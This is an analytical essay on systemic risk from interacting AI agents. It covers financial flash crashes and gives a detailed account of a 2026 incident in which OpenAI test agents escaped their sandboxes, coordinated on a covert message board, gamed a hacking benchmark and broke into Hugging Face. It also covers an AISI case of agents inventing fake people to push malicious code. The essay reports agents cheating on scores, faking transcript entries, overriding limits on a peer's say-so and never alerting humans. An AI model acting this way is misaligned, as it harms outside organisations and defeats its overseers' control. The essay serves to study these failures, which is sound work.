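
Copies of one model can also fail together without affecting one another, because they share its faults. If each of a hundred agents has a 1% chance of having a particular fault, one agent fails on average, whether the faults are independent or shared.

But suppose a business can cope with at most ten failures. With independent faults, the chance of exceeding ten is less than one in 100 million. With a shared fault it is 1%, because all hundred agents fail at once. People also get no early warning, because no agent fails before the rest.

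Failures in ordinary software can already spread faster than people can respond. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a Bank of England speech on AI and financial stability, gives the example of the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update disrupted its customers' operations in 2024.

AI agents may share habits as well as bugs. Besides the 18 of 30 agents that chose the same name for their branch of the code, Anthropic found several agents in a writing workshop that called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When it asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Those agents could talk to each other, but the ones with similar projects still failed in similar ways.

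Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs in a shared queue on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon flooded the system with background programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

This resembles the overfished lake, since an agent that asks less often than the others may lose its turn. The damage from the flood is hard to judge because Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have run if the agents had taken turns. But the experiment is a poor argument against communication, because Anthropic suggests more communication as the remedy, through a central forum where agents could agree on rules. It adds that this would depend on the model's willingness to collaborate.

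A skeptic would fix the queue without a forum. Its owner could limit each agent to one request a second, or a developer could train agents to wait longer after each refused request, as programs that share a network have done for decades.

Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to behave less alike, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation.

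### The crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented failure at machine speed is the American "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate American futures and stock markets. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary.

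Prices were already falling that afternoon because of the Greek debt crisis, and buyers were scarce. A mutual fund company then began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts that rise and fall with the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. Within the previous year, the company had made a sale at least as large using manual trading and programs that took account of price, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

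The program's rule interacted badly with the high-frequency traders, firms whose software trades very rapidly and avoids holding much for long. These firms bought some of the contracts and then resold them, largely to one another. If they pass the same 1,000 contracts around ten times, volume rises by 10,000, and the 9% rule requires the program to sell another 900 contracts, although no new buyer has appeared. The program did sell faster as volume rose.

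| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The selling program starts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, prices steady and then start to rise |
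| About 2:51 | The selling program stops |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

The five-second pause is close to a real-life channel test. It briefly removed the market through which the trading programs affected one another, without changing any trader's software, and prices then recovered. The selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it kept selling for another six minutes while prices rose. So the program alone can't explain the crash, and the state of the market also mattered. The pause isn't a clean test, though, because it stopped all trading and gave new buyers time to arrive.

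The earlier sale is the best evidence for individual fault because it suggests that a better selling program would have prevented the crash, although the market was calmer then. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit". According to Encyclopedia.pub, the Justice Department charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, in 2015 with using software to place thousands of deceptive E-Mini orders just before the crash.

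Skeptics can fit all of this into the amplifier claim by saying that a careless program and perhaps a dishonest trader were the faults, and that high-frequency traders amplified them. What happened next in individual shares is harder to fit into that claim.

Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares had software that paused trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for bad data or unusual risks. On 6 May, the software paused at many firms at about the same time. Some firms returned with worse offers, and a significant number left the market. Orders to sell at any price then met placeholder bids of as little as a penny, which firms had posted only because the rules required them to quote some price. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from the securities' values minutes earlier, and the exchanges cancelled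 those trades that evening.

Each pause was a sensible precaution, and one firm's pause would have done little harm. The damage came from many firms pausing at once, which makes this some of the best real-world evidence that a system can be unsafe even when each part is safe. It is limited as evidence about AI agents because the 2010 programs followed fixed rules and people at the firms made many of the decisions to stay out. The placeholder bids were also a design flaw that regulators could have found by looking at the rules alone.

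Three researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, nevertheless cited the crash in a 2025 essay as a precedent for interaction problems among AI agents. They put its cost at about $1 trillion, but that was mostly a paper loss that lasted minutes.

### Knight Capital

Automated systems can do ruinous damage at machine speed even when interaction between them is not the cause. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a mistake in its own software, and the SEC later fined it $12 million (SEC, 2013).

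In 2005 Knight moved some code in the program that sent its orders to the market. This broke a function that the firm no longer meant to use but never removed. In July 2012 Knight installed new code incorrectly, and some customers' orders began to trigger the broken function, which no longer detected when an order was complete and so kept sending more. In 45 minutes the program sent over four million orders while trying to fill 212, and Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute.

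Knight's loss was not a cascade in the strict sense, because one program repeated its own error. Other traders took the other side of Knight's orders, but the loss didn't depend on them malfunctioning. A check comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones would have caught the problem, and Knight could have installed one without anyone else's agreement. The SEC charged the firm under a rule, adopted in 2010, that already required such safeguards.

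People can respond slowly even when they have been warned. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Putting a person in charge of a fast system helps only if the warning reaches them in a form that makes clear they need to act.

Knight's loss supports the skeptics' view that communication adds little risk, since one firm was responsible for the fault and could have fixed it. In the 2010 crash, by contrast, a better selling program might have prevented the first stage, but no single firm could have stopped all the others from withdrawing from the market in the second.

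### What financial authorities expect

Financial authorities have begun to warn that AI agents could cause similar episodes. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November 2026 that traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data might all react alike to new information. Breeden makes the same point about agents that respond similarly to the same prompts, and she expects the danger to be worse if the agents' goals drift from the ones people gave them.

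Officials disagree more about how soon this could happen than about whether it could. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time. He already listed herding as a possibility (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Thirteen months later, he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, enlarge price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

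Experiments on herding have had mixed results. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) put language models into a simulated market that economists had used to study people, and found that the models' strategies varied less than people's, as Anthropic's results would suggest. But the models gave more weight to what an asset was worth, and they didn't produce the large bubbles that human traders do. Acting alike is dangerous when the shared judgement is bad, and the models' judgement in this experiment seems to have been fairly good.

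Mint's *Recall Black Monday?* describes a simulation, published by the European Central Bank, in which AI investors decided whether to pull their money out of a fund. Simple learning programs tended to stay or leave together, and they sometimes rushed out when nothing was wrong with the fund. Language models didn't rush out like this, but their predictions of what the other investors would do differed, which led to partial withdrawals that were hard to forecast. So language models may assess an asset similarly and still differ in how they predict one another's moves.

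Barr's other warning is about bank runs. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports his concern that legitimate agents acting for ordinary customers could move deposits fast enough to overwhelm the usual safeguards. This wouldn't require the agents to herd by mistake. Suppose a bank has enough cash to pay out 10% of its deposits. Its managers would have ten hours to find more if customers withdrew 1% an hour, but only ten minutes if agents withdrew 1% a minute.

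None of those agents has to be faulty. When a bank might run out of cash, an agent loyal to its customer should withdraw the money early, and the more loyal agents there are, the sooner the bank fails. Better alignment with the customer's wishes would make this worse. The agents also don't need to message each other, because they can all react to the same news or to visible signs that others are withdrawing. This therefore counts against the skeptics' second premise, that aligned agents do no serious harm together, much more than it counts against the claim that communication adds little.

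These warnings describe what could happen, and none reports a real cascade among AI agents. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) also uses imagined scenarios, including one in which trading agents on an electricity grid follow one another and destabilise prices. The lack of real cases is only mildly reassuring, because few agents have had the authority to cause one. In a 2026 survey reported by The Brussels Times (*Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*), 5% of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. Breeden says that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

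Central banks are trying to learn more before that changes. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) announced a simulated market, built with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, in which language models manage portfolios. Breeden hopes such work will show which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

### Limits, halts and varied suppliers

Skeptics can reply that engineers have long known how to contain fast failures. American stock exchanges have had market-wide halts since 1988. After the 2010 crash, the CFTC reported that the CME and ICE exchanges already rejected orders that had unreasonable prices or exceeded a maximum size. Regulators and exchanges then added a rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five. None of these measures required regulators or exchanges to understand or improve the traders' software.

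The same tools should work on AI agents, within limits. A rate limit slows each step of a cascade, but the cascade keeps growing if nobody uses the extra time to intervene. A halt stops the cascade if someone has set it to respond to the right signal. The market-wide halts never took effect on 6 May 2010 because prices didn't fall far enough. The newer rules also had gaps, as Encyclopedia.pub notes, and they failed to protect investors in August 2015, when the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from their underlying value.

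Using several suppliers reduces shared faults, and the Bank of England recommends it for other software. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank thinks recent outages at Microsoft and Google showed the danger of relying on one provider. If a business splits its hundred agents evenly among four suppliers, each with an independent 1% chance of a fault, the chance that all hundred fail drops from 1% to one in 100 million, but the chance that at least 25 fail rises from 1% to about 4%. Splitting therefore helps a business that can run on 75 agents but hurts one that needs all of them. The benefit also shrinks if the suppliers' models were trained on much the same data, as Barr fears.

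The opposing answer is that these tools need someone with the authority to use them. The CME could pause the E-Mini because every E-Mini trade went through its system. Shares traded in many places, so a pause for individual shares needed the SEC, the exchanges and the brokers' own regulator to act together, and they did so only after the crash. During the crash, the separate pauses that firms had set up for themselves made matters worse.

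Reid and colleagues find the same pattern among AI agents. Once agents from several organisations interact, no single organisation can apply the controls, which then depend on shared rules and public infrastructure. For some risks, no existing body can act. Breeden says central banks are still exploring whether markets need a way to stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a meltdown, and that having a person approve everything an agent does is probably unrealistic.

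Skeptics can fairly reply that even on the open internet, many parties each control a part. A website can limit how often anyone contacts it, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can shut off every copy there at once. A shutdown would not reach models that people have downloaded. It could also cause a shared failure, because every business that depends on the model would lose it at the same time. The Brussels Times reported a milder case from June 2026, when an American export order led a provider to suspend two advanced models, abruptly cutting off users in Europe.

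This reply is also in some tension with the priority claim. Rate limits and halts act on channels without changing the agents, so a skeptic who relies on them is recommending work on channels. That work may take little effort where a single owner can do it. Where nobody owns the whole system, someone first has to find out how strongly the agents affect one another, and a developer can't learn that from its own model. The SIPRI researchers point out that no framework requires or even enables AI laboratories to test their agents against each other's.

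## What communication added in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another. They got around both restrictions, and several hundred of them worked together on the break-in without any person telling them to. Both sides of the dispute can cite the incident, because the agents were already trying to cheat before they made contact but did far more afterward.

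Most of what the public knows about the incident comes from two reports of 26 August. One is by OpenAI, and the other is by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory.

### From a missing file to a break-in

The incident began in training, when the agents could reach only a few services, including an internal store of software packages. On 12 May, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the store into a message board. Two weeks later, agents were also using the store to reach the internet.

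By July the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task names a flaw in a program, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

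| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first note on the board |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package store |
| 27 June | An alert leads security staff to the board, but they let the test continue |
| 4 to 6 July | The agents' activity crashes the store, and OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the board |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
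| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up new boards |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posts them |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds join the attack |
| 12 July | Many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stop running at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
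| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 to 21 July | OpenAI investigates an alert, traces the break-in to its own agents and says so publicly |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents that used the main board between 8 and 13 July. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls IM1, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

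The attack was also pointless, because the agents already had all they needed for full marks. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task, and they only had to submit it. ExploitGym's published paper describes a further check that the agent used the intended flaw. OpenAI wasn't using this check, but the agents thought they had to pass it. From then on they spent most of their effort looking for a way to fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how it worked.

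### How the agents divided the work

The agent that started the main board had decided that its task was impossible. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and the first agent gave it its notes. The second agent came closest to managing the board, sending about 10% of the assignments there while it was active. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to it.

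Other agents looked for passwords, built shared tools or recruited volunteers for risky experiments. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents specialised in particular parts of the job, and a few coordinators assigned the work. Agents posted HOLD to reserve shared equipment and VETO to object to a plan.

These arrangements often failed. One agent invited vetoes on a high-stakes proposal, waited about 40 seconds and went ahead. Others ignored requests to pause or overwrote each other's work. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

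### What the investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much to read themselves, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught these agents making mistakes and can't rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the attacking agents had faked, although the fakes the investigators noticed were small and obvious.

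OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free computing that Wijk and colleagues value at about $400,000. They also acknowledge that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies. The investigators could not question IM1. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents.

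The most serious limit for this dispute is how OpenAI chose the transcripts. It searched for agents that had used the board or taken part in the intrusion, though most of the tens of thousands of agents it had launched never used the board. The investigators therefore had no comparison group of similar agents that worked alone throughout.

### The break-in without the board

Nobody has run the channel test on this incident, but the order of events gives some idea of how it would come out.

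Some of the misconduct did not depend on a working message board. OpenAI's table of events shows an agent back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, about 16 hours before the first message on any new board. On 9 July, two agents independently took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes, the sealed environments they were supposed to work in.

The attack on Hugging Face depended much more on the board. The agent that founded the board suggested looking for Hugging Face credentials. Agent 38148c took up the suggestion, found and posted some, then discovered a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose private data. A different agent confirmed the method and posted instructions, and another later became the first to run commands on the servers. About 20% of the active agents were working on Hugging Face before the method was public on the board, and soon afterwards over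 90% of the 533 then active were. Agent 38148c might have got in without the board, since it made two of the main discoveries itself, but hundreds of other agents would not have had those discoveries to use.

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group passed milestones that a long-lived single agent could not have reached. They base this partly on experiments in which agents risked their own tasks. Scoring is another example, because an agent shuts down once it submits an answer and so can never use what it might learn from being scored. With a board, agents about to finish could leave evidence for those still running, which an isolated agent can't do however long it runs.

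The board may also have prolonged the attack by spreading a false belief. Agents there told newcomers that OpenAI's scorer was strict, and hundreds of agents spent days on a problem that did not exist. An agent working alone might have submitted its flag once it had worked it out, and the scorer would have accepted it. Some agents had read ExploitGym's paper themselves, so the belief would have arisen without the board, but probably not in all of them.

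It is very likely, then, that the answer to the channel test is "yes" and that far fewer agents would have attacked Hugging Face without a board. That is enough to reject the claim that communication added nothing in this incident.

### What the agents wanted

The skeptics' best evidence is that the agents were usually already searching the package store for a way to cheat when they found the board where they met. They also understood what they were joining. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One called the attack "outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

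The investigators' analysis agents also tagged the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
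| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Almost every agent wanted something it thought would help it pass the test, while about a fifth mentioned helping others. That looks much more like many copies of one cheating agent than like honest agents corrupted by other agents. Accounts of the motive differ, as *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes, but in both the agents aimed to cheat. Hugging Face inferred that they were after the reference solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues put more weight on curiosity about the scorer.

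The table separates individual motives from group motives less cleanly than it appears to. Fooling the scorer was the main project on the board, so an agent could have picked up that aim there minutes before joining. The investigators also did not have time to check the tags closely.

Some agents also acted against their own interests. One had a very large budget left and hesitated to end its run for an experiment. After others urged it on, it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another promised to run an experiment, tried to put it off for two hours, and gave in when a peer said the result would save hundreds of others. Many of these agents believed they had already failed and so had little to lose, but an agent that cared only about its own score would still have had no reason to make the sacrifice.

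OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the clearest case of one agent changing another's conduct. An agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system recognised that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. A skeptic can say that the fault was in the first agent, which should have known that a peer had no power to authorise anything, but that agent had already stopped, and the other agent's message led it to resume.

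None of the agents alerted a human. The investigators' search found only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job or saw no way to do it, and others took their concerns to the board instead. This weakens the argument that a large group of agents will include one that speaks up. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of alerting a person, the chance that none would was about 1 in 170,000. Either the tendency to report was close to zero, or copies of one model made the same judgement, or both.

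The agents did restrain each other at times. One found that it could send email from a machine the agents had hacked, and considered politely asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It asked the other agents on the board to consent or veto. One vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea. The objector was apparently 38148c, which had originally found the Hugging Face credentials. Other agents declined to take part at all after reading the board. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) cites a similar controlled experiment, in which an open channel carried both a cheat and the objections to it.

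OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT can cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. This is close to a test of what better alignment would do, and the result supports the skeptics. But even a hundredfold improvement in each agent may not be enough among tens of thousands of agents, because a single one that breaks out can post its method for the rest.

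### What training had taught them

OpenAI lists four kinds of misalignment that contributed to the incident: cheating, refusing to give up on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from other agents. Only the last two require more than one agent.

Training had encouraged the cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI reviewed the records of one training run that contributed to IM1 and found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment increasingly often as training went on. IM1 was also meant to be persistent, and agents that spent more effort on a task were more likely to end up on the board.

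The communication seems to have come from training too. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to sub-agents and exchange information with them through an official tool. It believes this taught the models that collaborating is worthwhile, and that they then looked for other ways to do it when they lacked the tool. Often an agent left a note only as a reminder to itself, and another agent found it and realised that other agents were present. Over the training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

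In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the agents' behaviour with public models, mostly in sets of 64 runs. They easily elicited reckless hacking. When the Chinese model GLM 5.2 was given a spreadsheet to complete without the internet access it needed, it tried to break out in all 64 runs and expressed doubts about hacking in two. It did show some regard for ethics, expressing concern about making up data in 47 of the runs.

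Asking other agents for help was rare in every model Slocum and colleagues tested, but it became much more common when they added a sentence to the instructions saying that the model had been trained to collaborate. In another set-up, GLM 5.2 considered other agents in only 2% of runs, while its successor, GLM 5.3, did so in 92% and often went on to share a method of attack. The other agents were scripted, and Slocum and colleagues did not know what the real notes had said. But their results suggest that willingness to hack is common among current models, and that interest in peers is a separate trait that can change greatly from one version to the next.

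The channel test is complicated by OpenAI's report that the agents that rebuilt the board in July had been in training while the first board and the internet route were open. If training rewarded them for using the board, the channel partly shaped them, and removing it in July would not undo that. A complete test would prevent the agents from communicating from the start of training.

### The security reading

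Ordinary security failures also contributed to the incident. OpenAI's sandboxes did not isolate the agents. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that the customer versions have so that it could measure the models' full hacking ability. It also was not running its monitors of the models' written reasoning on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

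OpenAI also missed warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw an agent using the board in late May, and that the staff who traced the 27 June alert to the board decided the test did not need to stop. WeLiveSecurity describes the whole incident as a human failing, beginning with the person who forgot to supply a file, but accepts that agents working together may change one another's intentions. It recommends an automatic way to stop an agent that misbehaves.

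Hugging Face also had security problems. Users had left credentials exposed online, and its defences detected the attack but did not alert a person in time. In The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, security researchers describe the attack as noisy and its techniques as old. They were most impressed by its endurance, as it involved 17,600 actions over four and a half days. But they spoke in July, before OpenAI revealed the message board. The apparent single attacker was actually hundreds of agents sharing their work.

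This reading explains how the agents got out better than it explains what they did next. Even then, it doesn't fully explain how they got out, because they found several flaws that nobody had known about. The response to the crash of 4 July also shows the danger of treating such an episode purely as a software problem. The security team closed the holes it had found, removed shared credentials and erased the board as a side effect. The leaders of that response did not understand that the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered. OpenAI restarted the tests, and the agents had a new board within a day.

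Blocking the new channel would also have been ordinary security work, as a skeptic could fairly reply, but someone first had to realise that it was worth blocking.

### Mythos 5 at the UK AI Security Institute

Weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found agents running another company's model cooperating without permission. It was testing seven models on a hacking challenge and had deliberately given them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

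One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. So unplanned cooperation is not unique to OpenAI's training, although Anthropic may train its models to work together in similar ways.

Communication played a smaller part in this case. One agent, working persistently, took most of the actions, including the most serious, an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, talked themselves out of sending a single polite email. Because the models and settings differed, the comparison can't show that groups are more scrupulous about deceiving people, but it does illustrate that an agent can do alarming things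 largely by itself.

As at OpenAI, the task was hard, and errors in the instructions led some agents to believe they could not solve it legitimately. AISI adds that this is only part of the explanation, since agents misbehaved in some runs even when they had everything they needed.

### Larger groups and larger goals

OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test. The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that future groups of this kind will tend to aim for more than that. It says its argument loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on how swarms of agents could indirectly lead to an AI takeover.

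According to this argument, agents with ambitious goals have more reason to recruit others because they need more computing power and access than they have, while an agent with a modest goal can often reach it alone. As agents become more capable, fewer will get stuck on modest goals, so a growing share of the groups that form will have ambitious ones. Within a group, if members occasionally pick up new goals, the agents with the most ambitious goals will try hardest to win others over. When a company shuts such groups down, the most persistent and best hidden are the most likely to survive.

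The Foundation worries that ordinary agents could turn bad in a particular situation and, because they are alike, do so together. This could happen even if no agent secretly plotted against people from the start, so a developer could not rule it out by showing that its model has no consistent hidden goals.

The July incident gives the argument only partial support. The agents did recruit after getting stuck, and OpenAI found that some had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were gathering access and credentials for the group. But the group never adopted a larger aim than beating the test. The board's return after OpenAI erased it fits the point about survival, though training explains it at least as well. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that agents with a job to do were hard to convert to a grand ideology, which is some evidence against the step about ambitious goals spreading.

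Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that OpenAI presented its own control failure as proof of how powerful its models are, and that warnings of catastrophe help it do so. The models escaped, in Klonick's words, "because someone left the door open." Klonick thinks a law requiring a kill switch would treat the machine as the problem, and would rather have mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain their tests, and liability for harm to outsiders.

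Klonick does not join the commentators who claimed that OpenAI staged the break-in. Alderson points out in *The first known runaway AI agent* that Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI did, which would be odd if it were a marketing stunt.

Klonick's proposals make sense whichever side is right about communication. The diagnosis is less complete, because Klonick wrote a week before the public learned of the message board, and a missing barrier does not explain why hundreds of agents went to the same place.

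### Facts that would decide between the readings

The transcripts probably already contain some of the missing evidence, because they record what each agent was doing before it first read the board. If nearly all of the 700 attackers had already tried to get into systems they knew were off limits, the board mainly gave them better tools and a target. If many had done nothing worse than look for a shortcut, the board made them willing to do worse things.

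OpenAI could also compare the agents that found the board with agents that never did but ran the same model and had the same impossible tasks and as much time. If the agents that never found it attacked outside companies at a similar rate, communication added little. The comparison would be imperfect, since the agents that probed hardest were the most likely to find the board.

A rerun in a sealed copy of the environment would avoid that problem. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes how to rebuild a reported incident offline, together with a copy that lacks only the suspected cause, and run agents in both. Across the paper's replications, five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the cause present and in at most 1% without it.

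In the July incident, the agents used the package store both to communicate and to keep notes for themselves, so a control that only removed the store would not isolate the effect of communication. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) has a design that separates communication from memory, in which some agents share a store, some have a private one and some have none. A difference between shared and private stores would be due to communication, while a difference between private stores and none would be due to memory.

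The rerun should include a model that has learned to stop and report when a task is impossible. If its agents don't attack Hugging Face even when they share a store full of working exploits, the skeptics can say that alignment would have prevented the incident. If agents behave well with private stores but join the attack once they share one, the skeptics would have to explain why tests of each agent alone had missed the danger.
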